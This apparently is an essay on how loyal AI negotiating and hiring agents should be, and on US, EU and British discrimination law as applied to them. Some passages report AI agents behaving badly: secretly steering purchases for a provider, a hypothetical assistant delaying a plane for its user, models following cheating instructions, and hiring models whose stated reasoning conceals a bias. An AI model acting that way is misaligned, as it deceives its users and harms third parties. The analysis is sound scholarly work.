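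In a 1977 reply, Dauer and Leff questioned the comparison with friendship because a lawyer takes up the client's cause for money, whereas a friend's partiality comes from affection. The philosopher and lawyer Richard Wasserstrom had already raised a broader worry in *Lawyers as Professionals* (1975), that the role makes a lawyer "at best systematically amoral and at worst more than occasionally immoral" toward everyone but the client (quoted in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 25* notes). He attributed this to a "required indifference" to consequences that would normally matter, a phrase Lee (2010) highlights in *Roles and Moral Irrelevance*.

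Doctors, like lawyers, are partial to the people they serve, but in a passage excerpted in *Lawyer Distinguished From Other Professionals*, Wasserstrom observes that trying to cure disease is good in itself, while trying to win every lawsuit is not. Bargaining over a price is more like trying to win a lawsuit. An extra $500 for a car's owner is $500 less for the buyer, so we need some further reason to think an AI agent's partiality does any good.

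One defence of loyalty to a client is that partial advocates make the whole system work better. In court, each side presents its best case and a judge decides between them. David Luban argues in *Lawyers and Justice* (1988) that a role can excuse harmful conduct only as far as the institution behind it deserves support. He finds the case for the institution strong in criminal defence, where an advocate protects an individual against the state. In most civil cases, he thinks the adversary system is just no worse than the alternatives, which is too weak a reason to excuse serious harm to others.

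A car sale has even less institutional support. No judge hears both sides, and neither side can force the other to produce documents. The buyer may have no agent, or one that ignores her budget.

Arthur Applbaum's *Ethics for Adversaries* (1999) challenges the idea that a role can change what an act is. A lawyer who tries to make someone believe something false may call this vigorous advocacy, but she is also deceiving that person. Applbaum argues that adversaries have to justify their conduct to the people it harms, and that citing their profession's rules isn't enough. The same applies to an AI agent whose instructions describe lying to a supplier as a negotiating tactic.

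### Whether business is a game with its own rules

Albert Carr defended deception in business more openly in *Is Business Bluffing Ethical?* (1968), which compared business to poker. Nobody thinks worse of a poker player for bluffing, because bluffing is part of the game, and Carr thought business people should likewise judge one another by the rules of business rather than by private morality. On this view, an agent that falsely says the owner won't go below $8,500 is just playing the game well.

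The comparison with poker works only if everyone knows they are playing. Poker players choose to join the game and can, at least in principle, afford to lose their stakes, but a buyer who needs a car to get to work hasn't chosen to play. People outside the game can also lose, such as the customers of a shop that overpaid its supplier because of a bluff.

Thomas Carson gives a narrower defence in *Second Thoughts About Bluffing* (1993). He argues that a false statement is a lie only if the speaker vouches for its truth, and that experienced negotiators don't vouch for what they say about their limits. He thinks misstating one's position is usually acceptable when there is good reason to believe the other side is doing the same, and usually wrong otherwise. His view would excuse the bluff about $8,500 between two dealers but probably not against a first-time buyer. It would not excuse an invented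 rival offer, which the other side is meant to take as fact.

Joseph Heath offers a different test in *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* (2014). He argues that society lets businesses pursue profit because competition usually lowers prices and improves products. Businesses should therefore not profit in ways that defeat this purpose, such as exploiting customers' ignorance or harming outsiders, even if the law allows it. Athletes have similar reasons to play hard but not take performance-enhancing drugs.

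Heath's test separates tactics that Carr would treat alike. Refusing a low offer is ordinary competition. Hiding a faulty gearbox makes a buyer pay for something she isn't getting, and if it becomes common, buyers will stop trusting honest sellers too. Bluffing about the lowest price a seller will accept does less damage, but it can prevent a worthwhile deal if the buyer believes it and leaves.

The test is less useful against discrimination. In the car example, group pricing reduces the total gains from trade by about $42 per buyer met, so Heath's reasoning counts against it. But if group B buyers would all pay between $15,000 and $17,000, the best single price would be $15,000, which no group A buyer would pay. With separate prices, group B would still pay $15,000 and three-quarters of group A could buy at $9,500. Group pricing would make some people better off and nobody worse off. So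 an objection to treating people differently because of their race can't rest only on efficiency.

### When the agent is software serving millions

Fried's defence is much weaker when the agent is software. People need room to favour their friends because they could hardly have lives of their own if every stranger had an equal claim on their time. An AI agent has no such friendships to protect, and it gives up no private life by considering the buyer's interests.

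The owner may still favour herself by seeking a good price, and she may use a tool to do it. But using a tool does not permit her to do anything that it would be wrong for her to do directly. If it would be wrong for her to tell the buyer that the gearbox is sound, it is equally wrong to have an agent tell him.

The friendship comparison is even stranger when the same model also represents the buyer. Agency law allows one agent to act for both sides of a deal, but section 8.06 of the American Law Institute's Restatement requires the agent to deal fairly with each and tell each about the other. Two copies of a model with separate instructions may be more like two brokers from the same firm. Either way, the company that trains the model chooses how agents will behave on both sides of many deals, so its role is closer to setting the rules for those deals than to taking part in them.

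Most people would have good reason to accept a rule against factual lies, because they will sometimes buy and sometimes sell. An owner whose agent invents offers may gain $300 today and lose $300 next month to someone else's agent, and nobody can rely on what agents say. They could also accept hard bargaining, since each would have an agent pushing for a good price. This argument assumes that everyone has an adequate agent, so it is weaker for people who don't.

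Group pricing doesn't even out in the same way. A group B buyer pays more whenever an agent identifies her group, and her group brings her no offsetting discount later. If agents met a million buyers like those in the example, group pricing would gain owners about $83 million and group A buyers about $111 million, while group B buyers would lose about $236 million. One prejudiced dealer can do only a little of this damage, and buyers can go to another dealer, but switching is unlikely to help if most dealers use the same model.

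Carr's poker analogy also weakens at scale. A convention of bluffing protects only people who know about it, and those who trust an algorithm's numbers more than a person's may not realise that the convention applies to software.

Heath's argument holds up best because it is about the purpose of markets, not the agent's relationship with its client. If anything, the argument is more urgent for software, because a single update to a widely used agent could make its statements unreliable in thousands of markets at once, while a dishonest human broker can mislead only so many customers a day.

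### How loyal an AI agent should be

Riedl and Desai propose training AI agents to be loyal to their principals except where this would break the law. They worry mainly about agents that secretly serve someone else. For example, a user asks for a product under $500. The agent buys it for $450 because its provider has a deal with the seller, and the user never learns that another seller offered it for $425.

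Riedl and Desai extend this worry to good causes. In another example, an agent passes over the cheapest record player for one whose seller has promised to help end animal cruelty, a cause the agent learned to value in training. They think this would also breach the duty of loyalty, since the user pays for someone else's values. They have a point, since few people would trust a shopping agent that quietly spent their money on causes its developer liked.

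But if the law is the only limit on loyalty, an agent should charge group B $10,500 whenever no statute covers that kind of group pricing. Human agents are less likely to exploit every such gap in the law, because they may feel ashamed or worry about their reputation. In Köbis and colleagues' experiments, people followed instructions to cheat far less often than language models did. A legal limit that works tolerably well for human brokers may therefore be too loose for AI agents.

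*AI loyalty* (Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues, 2020) proposes that AI assistants should put users' interests first, and reports an objection from the AI researcher Stuart Russell. In his example, a man has accidentally agreed to two dinners on the same night, one with his wife for their twentieth anniversary and one with the secretary-general, who is flying in. His loyal AI assistant delays the secretary-general's plane. Russell argues that an assistant could stay within the law and still unscrupulously violate social norms. His remedy is for the AI to judge actions by their consequences for everyone.

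Aguirre and colleagues reply that a truly loyal assistant would share its user's concern for other people. A decent person, for example, wouldn't want to strand a planeload of passengers to avoid an awkward phone call. Aguirre and colleagues suggest that advanced assistants could let users set how much weight to give other people's interests, above a required minimum. The minimum matters because, as they admit, users' own values would not restrain those who don't care about others. Before doing something questionable, an assistant could also ask the user to reconsider.

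The car example shows what such a weight can and can't do. Suppose the agent values each dollar a buyer gains at a fraction w of a dollar gained by the owner. For a group whose highest limit is H, the best price is then:

p = (8,000 + (1 − w) × H) / (2 − w)

If the result is below $9,000, the agent charges $9,000. With no weight on the buyer, the prices are the original $9,500 and $10,500. At w = 0.25, they fall to about $9,286 and $10,143. At w = 0.5, they are $9,000 and about $9,667. The two groups pay the same price only when w reaches 0.75, where the agent gives the buyer's interests almost as much weight as the owner's.

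A minimum weight therefore makes the agent bargain less hard with everyone but does little to make it treat groups equally. Equal treatment needs its own rule, such as a ban on using race to set a price. That ban would cost the owner about $83 for each buyer the agent meets. Setting w at 0.75 would cost her more, because selling to everyone at $9,000 earns only $1,000 per buyer, and the agent would do much less of the bargaining she wanted it for.

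Aguirre and colleagues also allow a small exception to the legal limit on loyalty. If a user racing to hospital asks a self-driving car to go five miles an hour over the speed limit, the assistant could remind him of the law and let him accept responsibility. That may be sensible in an emergency, but it would be a bad model for pricing. Even if the owner accepts legal responsibility for charging group B more, the buyer still pays the extra money and never agreed to it.

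Researchers also disagree about whose interests should count. Kolt makes inclusivity one of the principles for governing AI agents. Desai and Riedl object that weighing the values of many stakeholders can lead to paralysis unless somebody decides whose preferences come first. This is a fair criticism of an agent that has to balance everyone's interests in every sale. It is much less of a problem for an agent that serves its user within a few fixed limits, because that agent only has to avoid forbidden methods and doesn't have to rank anyone's interests.

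Developers also have duties to users when they impose such limits. In *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, Lange (2026) argues that a developer whose assistant people come to rely on owes them loyalty, care, good faith and candour. Under the duty of loyalty, the developer may not put a third party's interests ahead of the user's. Yet Lange allows developers to change an assistant to obey the law, prevent abuse or protect third parties. The developer must tell users about the change, and its real reason must be to protect others, with no use of safety as a cover for a commercial motive.

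Lange explains that users can't reasonably expect a developer to preserve a configuration it can't legally operate. This supports an update that stops an agent from discriminating illegally. It gives less support to one that stops the agent from bargaining hard, which is usually legal and may be why the user chose the agent. Lange leaves developers more freedom in an assistant's original design, since people who start using it accept it as it is. A developer that wants its agent to bargain less hard with buyers should therefore say so from the beginning.

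### Why loyalty does not excuse discrimination

Where the law forbids pricing or hiring by group, a user can't lawfully instruct her agent to do it, and the duty of loyalty ends there. Cases the law doesn't cover are harder. In those cases, the usual argument for loyalty, that it benefits the user, would justify any profitable discrimination, including charging Black buyers more.

A price difference between groups needs a reason that the people paying more could accept. A discount for students or pensioners may pass this test, since most people expect to be both young and old at some point and many accept that people on low incomes should pay less. Quoting a buyer $667 more because other people of her race tend to pay more does not pass. If her own limit is $9,600, the agent has priced her out because of what strangers would pay.

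An agent that discovered each buyer's limit from the conversation would not need to use groups. If it charged everyone exactly that limit, the owner would gain an average of $2,500 per buyer met, far more than from group pricing. The complaint of direct unequal treatment would mostly disappear, because the agent would treat buyers according to their own circumstances. The result would still be unequal, with group B paying $11,000 on average and group A $10,000. It would also remain an open question how much an agent should take from someone because it can.

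### Why it excuses very little deception

Loyalty requires an agent to withhold the user's reservation price, but not to lie about it. Lies about facts are wrong for the agent for the same reasons they are wrong for the user. They may amount to fraud, and they make every honest agent harder to believe. Serving the user probably doesn't require lying either, since the most profitable model in Andon Labs' simulated business never lied.

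Bluffing about limits is more defensible between experienced negotiators who both expect it, but an agent often can't tell whether it is dealing with an experienced negotiator. A consumer agent should therefore avoid bluffing by default, at least with people who may not expect it. This could put its user at a disadvantage when the other side bluffs freely, and nobody seems to have measured how large that disadvantage is.

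An agent should also be truthful about whom it represents. Riedl and Desai argue that developers should treat this disclosure as part of honesty, and give the example of bots that book restaurant tables and resell them. A restaurant may be willing to take a booking from a regular customer's agent but not from a reseller's, and it can't make that choice if the bot hides whom it represents.

### Why it excuses most hard bargaining

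The owner wanted an agent that would ask for a high price, refuse to lower it and walk away from the deal, and the buyer is free to bargain just as hard. An agent that holds back out of sympathy for the buyer gives away the owner's money.

The main exception is when the buyer lacks information or is mistaken, as with the useless rust treatment or an agent that exceeds her budget. Her agreement then doesn't show that the deal is good for her. Heath's argument also applies here, because markets don't serve people well when sellers compete to exploit confusion. An agent that can see such a mistake should point it out, or at least not base its price on it.

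Need differs from ignorance because the buyer who must have a car by Monday gains from getting one, even if she pays an extra $1,000. If other sellers have similar cars, she can refuse, and the agent has little power over her. If this is the only car she can get in time, the seller briefly has a monopoly, and the price reflects her lack of alternatives more than the car's quality.

Loyalty alone can't settle whether the agent should use that power. Many owners would take the extra $1,000, but others would be embarrassed to learn how their agent got it. A general instruction to get the best price doesn't show that the owner would want to profit from this buyer's emergency. The agent can find out by asking, as Aguirre and colleagues suggest for requests that seem morally doubtful.

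## When does discrimination by a user's agent break the law?

An American company with at least 15 employees breaks federal law if its agent rejects job applicants because of their race or sex. A private person whose agent makes the same distinctions usually breaks federal law only when the distinction is based on race. EU and British law cover more private hiring and more of the prices that shops and dealers charge, but they also give homeowners more freedom to choose a lodger by sex than by race.

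The table shows which federal statutes forbid each kind of unequal treatment in four cases. It assumes that the law attributes the agent's choices to its user, which is not always certain.

| What the agent does | Race | Sex | Age | Disability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screens applicants for a company | Title VII (15 employees) and section 1981 (any size) | Title VII (15 employees) | Age Discrimination in Employment Act (20 employees) | Americans with Disabilities Act (15 employees) |
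| Shortlists nannies for a family | Section 1981, with some doubt | None | None | None |
| Filters people for a homeowner's spare room | Section 1982, with some doubt | None, apart from limits on advertising | None | None, apart from limits on advertising |
| Sells a car for a private owner | Sections 1981 and 1982 | None | None | None |

### A company's agent screens applicants

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers from rejecting applicants because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It applies to employers with 15 or more employees in at least 20 weeks of the current or previous year. The Americans with Disabilities Act has the same threshold. The Age Discrimination in Employment Act protects people aged 40 and over and applies to employers with 20 or more employees.

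The disability statute also restricts criteria that screen out disabled people unintentionally. Suppose an agent interviews applicants by phone and scores how fluently they speak. If this screens out people who stammer, the employer has to show that fluency is related to the job and that the test is a business necessity. An employer would find this easier to show when hiring a radio presenter than when hiring a bookkeeper.

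Smaller employers still have to comply with section 1981, which dates from the Civil Rights Act of 1866 and applies to employers of any size. It gives everyone the same right to make and enforce contracts "as is enjoyed by white citizens". A shop with six staff would therefore break federal law if its agent rejected applicants because they were Black, but not if it rejected them because they were women.

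White applicants and men have the same protection as anyone else. The Supreme Court held in *McDonald v. Santa Fe Trail* (1976) that both Title VII and section 1981 protect white workers, and in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025) that members of a majority group don't need extra evidence to bring a Title VII claim. This matters for current agents because most of the newer models that Gao and colleagues tested slightly favoured Black or female names. An employer can't correct this preference by adding points for the disfavoured group, because Title VII also bans adjusting employment test results by race or sex.

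The statutes differ in how much the characteristic must have mattered. Under Title VII, an employer breaks the law if race or sex was one of the motives for a decision. Section 1981 requires the plaintiff to prove more. In *Comcast v. National Association of African American-Owned Media* (2020), a Black-owned media company claimed that Comcast had refused to carry its channels because of race. The Supreme Court ruled that the company had to show it would have got the contract if not for race.

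Suppose an agent marks down a Black applicant because of her name, but she also lacks a licence the job requires. She could win a Title VII claim, although she would get no damages if the employer proved it would have rejected her anyway. She would lose under section 1981, because a white applicant without a licence would not have got the job either. If she had applied to the six-person shop, section 1981 would be the only one of these statutes she could use.

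### A family's agent shortlists nannies

A family whose only employee is a nanny falls far below every size threshold in the employment statutes, so its agent can skip men, applicants over 50 or applicants with a disability without breaking federal law.

The law on race is less clear. Section 1981 covers private contracts, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Runyon v. McCrary* (1976), which stopped private schools from turning away Black children. But Justice Powell wrote separately that the statute might not reach contracts that create a close personal association, such as hiring a babysitter or a housekeeper. He reasoned that people filling such roles are usually selective for reasons other than race.

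Powell's reasoning fits poorly when an agent does the choosing. A parent who meets four candidates and trusts one of them has made a personal choice, but an agent that sorts 300 online profiles and discards those with Black-sounding names does so before the parent can form an impression of anyone. A court that accepted Powell's exception could still refuse to apply it to the agent's screening.

Local law may be stricter. New York City's Human Rights Law has covered domestic workers since March 2022, even in a household that employs only one, so the family's agent could not lawfully reject applicants there just for being men.

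### A homeowner's agent filters people for a spare room

The Fair Housing Act prohibits discrimination in selling, renting or financing homes on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex, disability, familial status or national origin (Department of Housing and Urban Development [HUD], 2026). Familial status mainly means having children, and the list doesn't include age.

The Act exempts owners who live in a building with no more than four households, often called the "Mrs. Murphy" exemption. A separate exemption covers some owners who sell or rent a single-family house, but an owner loses it by using a broker or anyone else in the business of renting homes. A listing company that supplies an AI agent might count as such a business. The homeowner with a spare room wouldn't be affected, because the Mrs. Murphy exemption has no such condition.

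The exemption lets an owner choose a lodger by sex, but the Act still forbids advertisements and other statements that indicate a preference, which could include an agent's message that "the owner would prefer a woman". The federal appeals court for the western states read the Act more narrowly in a 2012 case about Roommate.com, a site that asked users about their sex, sexual orientation and children, and used the answers to match them. The court held that the Act doesn't apply to choosing someone to share one's home, so neither the questions nor the matching broke it.

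For race, the homeowner also has to consider section 1982. It comes from the same 1866 Act as section 1981 and gives all citizens the same right as white citizens to buy and lease property. It has no exception for small landlords, so an agent that rejects Black applicants for a basement flat with its own kitchen exposes the owner to a claim. The law is less clear about a room in the owner's living space. The court in the Roommate.com case was reluctant to let the government regulate whom people live with, and another court might limit section 1982 for the same reason.

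### A private seller's agent asks some buyers for more

Suppose the car owner's agent quotes higher prices to buyers with Black-sounding names. Section 1981 covers the terms of a contract as well as the chance to make one, and section 1982 covers personal property such as cars. Neither exempts private individuals. A Black buyer who can prove that he would have got the lower price if not for his race therefore has a federal claim, even if the owner rarely sells cars.

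A woman who gets the higher quote because of her sex has no claim under either statute. The Civil Rights Act's ban on discrimination in public accommodations doesn't help her either, because it covers places such as hotels, restaurants and theatres, and doesn't mention sex. The profitable group pricing in the earlier example would be illegal if the groups were races, but legal under federal law if they were men and women.

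Paying by instalments can change this, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers every aspect of a credit transaction. The protected grounds, as listed by LexBlog, include sex, marital status, age and income from public assistance. But the Act binds only those who regularly give credit. A private owner who lets one buyer pay over six months isn't a creditor under the Act, while a dealership that routinely arranges loans generally is. The dealership's agent can't offer a woman a worse interest rate because of her sex, though federal law lets it charge her more for the car.

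Some states close that gap for businesses. California's Unruh Civil Rights Act bans sex discrimination by business establishments, which would include a dealership but not an ordinary owner selling her own car. New Jersey goes further and forbids any person to refuse to sell to someone because of sex or several other characteristics, though quoting a higher price might not count as a refusal.

### Showing intent when a model drew the distinction

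Most of these claims depend on disparate treatment, which requires discriminatory intent. If a homeowner tells her agent to ignore messages from Black applicants, the instruction shows her intent. Intent is harder to show when an owner asks only for the best price and her agent raises the price for applicants with certain names. She never thought about race, and software has no motive that a court could examine in the usual way.

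The buyer's best argument is that intent to discriminate doesn't require prejudice. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), an employer made women pay more than men into a pension fund because women live longer on average. The statistics were accurate and the employer wasn't acting out of dislike for women, but the Supreme Court held that it had broken Title VII by treating individuals according to the average for their sex. An agent that charges someone more because of what her group tends to pay uses the same kind of reasoning.

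Under *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), an employer discriminates under Title VII if changing an employee's sex would have changed the employer's decision. This test is hypothetical for a human manager, but anyone with access to an agent can run it by resubmitting an application under a different name.

The defendant can reply that the people in these cases knew what distinction they were drawing. The pension fund's managers wrote a rule that mentioned sex, whereas the car's owner did not know her agent was reading names this way. A defendant might also cite *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), which upheld a hiring preference for veterans, nearly all of whom were men. The Court said that proving intentional discrimination required showing that lawmakers acted because of the harm to women, not merely in spite of it.

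*Feeney* concerned a neutral rule, and a model that responds to the name itself isn't applying a neutral rule. The defence is also much weaker once the user knows about the bias. An employer that keeps using a screening agent after an audit shows that it marks down Black names has knowingly chosen a procedure that sorts people by race. The Supreme Court hasn't settled whether the model's distinction counts as the user's own intent when the user had no warning.

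The test for causation is also hard to apply because agents often give different answers to identical requests. Suppose tests show that an agent quotes more than $9,000 to 60% of buyers when they have Black-sounding names, but to only 20% of the same buyers when they have white-sounding names. At least 40 of every 60 buyers who got a high quote under a Black-sounding name would not have got one under a white-sounding name. A Black buyer who got a high quote can therefore say that race probably made the difference.

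If the rates were 30% and 20%, they would guarantee that race made the difference in only 10 of every 30 high quotes. The agent would still be discriminating, but a buyer relying on the rates alone would not meet the usual civil standard, which requires a claim to be more likely true than not. In general, the rates alone meet that standard only when race at least doubles the chance of the bad outcome. Rerunning the buyer's own conversation many times could provide better evidence. The model's written reasoning is less useful because it may not mention the preference, as in Karvonen and Marks's hiring tests.

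### Why disparate impact matters more for software

Name-swap tests don't detect the disadvantage to women when an agent marks down career breaks, which women take more often than men. The agent would treat a man with the same break equally badly, and no one intended to reject women, so the women could challenge the practice only under a disparate impact theory.

*Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, sets out the statute's three steps for a disparate-impact claim. An applicant must first show that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer does so, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with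 less impact. With the career breaks, the alternative might be to score people's experience regardless of when they gained it.

Title VII and the disability statute allow disparate-impact claims, but not every statute does. The Supreme Court has also accepted them under the age statute, but two federal appeals courts have held that only existing employees, not applicants, can bring them, which matters to the older applicants in *Mobley v. Workday*. Section 1981 requires intent, so the nanny and the car buyer cannot rely on disparate impact. In housing, the Supreme Court recognised disparate-impact claims in *Inclusive Communities* (2015), which helps people rejected by a large landlord's agent but not those rejected by an exempt homeowner's agent.

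### What federal agencies have done since 2025

The federal government has largely stopped enforcing disparate-impact liability. On 23 April 2025, the White House's executive order *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025) made it federal policy to eliminate that liability "to the maximum degree possible". According to the White House's fact sheet, agencies must give such enforcement low priority and reassess pending investigations, lawsuits and consent judgments. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition that opposes the order, objects that it also pushes agencies to ask courts to lift orders the agencies have already won.

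The EEOC acted first on its pending cases. Franczek P.C.'s *EEOC to Close All Pending Disparate Impact Investigations by September 30, 2025* describes an internal memo in which the agency told staff to close every charge based solely on disparate impact by September 30. Staff then had a month to send the people who filed those charges "right to sue" letters, which gave them 90 days to file their own lawsuits.

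In June 2026 the commission made this a long-term policy. The EEOC's *National Enforcement Plan* (2026), which runs to 2029, says the agency will not start or continue disparate-impact lawsuits and will avoid the theory in investigations as far as possible. The EEOC acknowledges in the plan that Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, but argues that intentional discrimination is worse and that its resources are limited. On 28 October it voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on arrest and conviction records, which had warned employers that blanket exclusions could have an unlawful disparate impact. An agent told to reject anyone with a record would be applying such an exclusion.

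Five days after the enforcement plan, the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's guidelines on selection procedures, the source of the four-fifths rule, were unconstitutional. It objected that the guidelines allow employers to be held liable for unequal results regardless of their likely intent, which pressures them to make decisions by race. Its main example was New Haven, Connecticut, which threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done better. The Supreme Court ruled in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) that doing so was itself illegal discrimination.

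The opinion would make each of the three steps harder for applicants. They would have to show early on that the practice itself caused the disparity and that nothing else explains it. The employer would have to show only that the practice was rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. Applicants would also need specific evidence that an available alternative worked equally well. On this reading, the women with career breaks would probably lose, because an employer can easily say that continuous experience is helpful.

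Even so, an employer whose agent responds to names is in a weak position, because the opinion still allows liability for arbitrary practices with no plausible relation to the job, and an applicant's name has none. The employer would answer that the relevant practice is using the agent, which is rational as a whole. An applicant should therefore challenge the decision to let the agent see names, and propose removing them as the alternative.

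Because of the opinion's concern about race-based decisions, an employer is safer acting on a name-swap audit than on a count of who reached the shortlist. If it drops a model because the shortlists contain too few Black candidates, the Office of Legal Counsel would regard that as a decision made by race. Dropping a model because changing the name changes its answer ends unequal treatment, whichever group gains.

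Other agencies have followed the same course:

- **Housing.** In January 2026 HUD proposed to remove its disparate-impact rules and leave the question to the courts. In August HUD proposed a similar change to its rules for organisations that receive its funding, and the January proposal was still not final. The Justice Department had already removed disparate impact from its own funding rules in December 2025, as the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* records.
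- **Credit.** The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau went furthest. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* page describes a final rule of 22 April 2026 that deleted the "effects test" and declared that the credit statute doesn't recognise disparate impact. The rule took effect on 21 July, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*.
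- **Consumer protection.** In August 2026 the Federal Trade Commission also gave up such cases, as reported in Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. In 2022 it had accused a group of car dealerships of charging Black and Latino customers more in fees and financing.

### What the agencies cannot change

The Justice Department's opinion doesn't amend Title VII or end private and state-law claims, as the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out. A rejected applicant can still bring a disparate-impact case in federal court. But she will have to pay a lawyer or find one who will take the case for a share of the damages, and the EEOC's investigators won't be there to gather evidence about how the agent works.

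Disparate-impact liability is most secure in employment, because Title VII itself provides for it. In housing, it rests on the Supreme Court's reading of the Fair Housing Act, and HUD can't overturn that reading. HUD says its proposal wouldn't change anyone's rights or obligations.

Of the three areas, credit has the weakest basis for disparate-impact claims, because the statute doesn't mention disparate impact and the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether the statute covers it. The old regulation based its disparate-impact test on the Act's legislative history. The NCLC, a consumer-law centre, notes that this test had stood largely unchanged since 1977 and argues that Congress, the courts and regulators had all supported it. Lawyers at Greenberg Traurig think it unclear whether courts will accept the bureau's new reading. They may not, because in *Loper Bright* (2024), which HUD's proposal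 cites, the Supreme Court told judges to interpret statutes themselves instead of deferring to agencies, so the bureau's new interpretation doesn't bind courts any more than its old one did.

### States that still provide for disparate impact

Several states have strengthened their own rules while federal agencies have withdrawn:

- **California** has applied its employment discrimination rules, including those on disparate impact, expressly to automated decision systems since October 2025. They cover employers with five or more employees. A separate statute prohibits housing practices with an unjustified discriminatory effect.
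- **Illinois** has since January 2026 forbidden employers to use AI that has the effect of discriminating in hiring, or to use ZIP codes as a stand-in for a protected characteristic.
- **New Jersey** adopted detailed disparate-impact rules in December 2025 for employment, housing, lending, public accommodations and contracts.
- **New York** wrote disparate impact in employment into its Human Rights Law the same month.

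In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance saying they would keep enforcing federal and state civil rights protections in housing, lending and employment, according to the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA, 2026). The 2025 executive order could lead to a conflict with these states because it directs the US Attorney General to consider whether federal authority overrides state laws, as the National Association of Realtors explains. But an executive order can't cancel a state statute by itself, and Title VII expressly allows state laws that protect workers more than it does.

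For a company that hires nationally, state rules may matter more than the change in federal enforcement. Although the EEOC will no longer investigate the company's agent for disparate impact, an applicant in Chicago could still bring a claim against the company under Illinois law.

### The same four cases in the European Union

EU directives require each member state to pass its own discrimination law, so the details vary by country. In employment, the directives cover race, sex, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation, and they apply to employers of any size. They prohibit direct discrimination, which resembles disparate treatment, and indirect discrimination, which resembles disparate impact. A neutral practice that puts a group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. "Necessary" is much harder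 to meet than the Office of Legal Counsel's "convenient or helpful" standard.

An employer's ignorance of how its agent works is also a weaker defence in the EU than in the United States. In *Dekker* (1990), a Dutch training centre refused to hire a pregnant woman because its insurer would not cover the cost of her leave. The EU's Court of Justice held that an employer who discriminates by sex is liable without proof of fault. That reasoning would apply to an employer who does not know that its agent is rejecting women.

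A family hiring a nanny has much less freedom in the EU than in the United States. Britain, then a member state, exempted private households and employers with five or fewer employees from its ban on sex discrimination in employment. The European Court of Justice ruled in 1983 that these exemptions were too broad. It accepted that respect for private life might justify choosing by sex for certain jobs in a home, but not for all. A family that wanted a woman to bathe an elderly relative would have a better argument than one that simply preferred female nannies.

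Two directives on goods and services available to the public are relevant to the spare room and the car. Directive 2000/43 covers racial discrimination and expressly includes housing. Directive 2004/113 covers sex discrimination but leaves out dealings within private and family life. It also allows differences in treatment that are justified by a legitimate aim, and its preamble gives the example of privacy and decency when someone offers accommodation in part of their own home. A homeowner's agent could probably filter lodgers by sex on that basis. The race directive has no such exception for lodgers, although its preamble also calls for respect for private life.

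Some countries have used that reference to private life to exempt close relationships. Germany's General Equal Treatment Act, as enacted in 2006, excluded relationships of special closeness or trust from its rules on private contracts. This exemption can cover letting a room where the landlord lives. The Act banned race discrimination in any offer to the public, but sex discrimination mainly in mass transactions, such as buying a train ticket. An owner's one-off car sale would fall under the race rule but not the sex rule, so a German buyer might be in the same position as an American one.

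Directive 2004/113 plainly bars a dealership from charging women more for the same car. Accurate statistics would not justify the higher price. In *Test-Achats* (2011) the Court struck down an exception that let insurers charge men and women different premiums, even though it required reliable data about their risks. EU law gives people less protection against age and disability discrimination in sales, because its general directive on those grounds applies only to work.

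### The same four cases in Great Britain

The Equality Act 2010 brings these rules into one statute for England, Wales and Scotland. It covers employers of every size, and applicants can prove direct discrimination without showing a hostile motive. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a council let people swim free from pension age, then 60 for women and 65 for men. Mr and Mrs James were both 61, and only he had to pay. The council wanted to help pensioners, but the House of Lords held that it had discriminated directly, because he would have swum free but for his sex.

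Applicants may have a claim for indirect discrimination even if an agent's model is too opaque for them to explain why it disadvantages their group. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), civil servants had to pass a skills test to be eligible for promotion. Ethnic minority candidates passed at about 40% of the rate of white candidates, and nobody knew why. The UK Supreme Court ruled that the claimants only had to show that the test put their group at a disadvantage, not the reason for it. The employer could still try to justify the test.

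The Act has no general exemption for nannies, so a family can insist on a woman only if the work genuinely requires one and the requirement is proportionate. The spare room falls under an exception for small premises where the owner lives and shares facilities such as a kitchen with the lodger, but the exception doesn't cover race. The homeowner's agent may therefore reject applicants for being men but not for being Black. American law makes the same distinction less clearly, through several statutes and court decisions.

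A car dealer's agent may not charge more because of a buyer's race or sex, since the Act applies to anyone who provides goods or services to the public. It is less clear that the Act covers a private owner selling her only car. If it doesn't, it gives the buyer no remedy for a higher price, even one based on race. In the United States, section 1981 would give him a remedy if the reason was race.

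## Who is liable, and how could the injured person prove it?

When an agent discriminates, the person or business using it is the one most likely to be liable, but an American court has held that the software's supplier can be liable too. An injured person may find it harder to prove discrimination than to find someone to sue, because she doesn't see how the agent treated anyone else.

### What the user answers for

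If the car's owner hired a human broker who quoted Black buyers higher prices, she could be liable even if she hadn't asked him to, depending on how much control she had over his work. Employers are generally liable for wrongs their employees commit in the course of their jobs. The US Supreme Court applied this rule to housing in *Meyer v. Holley* (2003), after a salesman allegedly obstructed an interracial couple's attempt to buy a house. His company could be liable for his actions, but its owner wasn't personally liable merely for owning it.

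Software can't legally be an agent, so these rules don't apply to it directly. Courts can reach a similar result by treating what the software does as the user's own conduct. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument and awarded the passenger about C$650 in damages.

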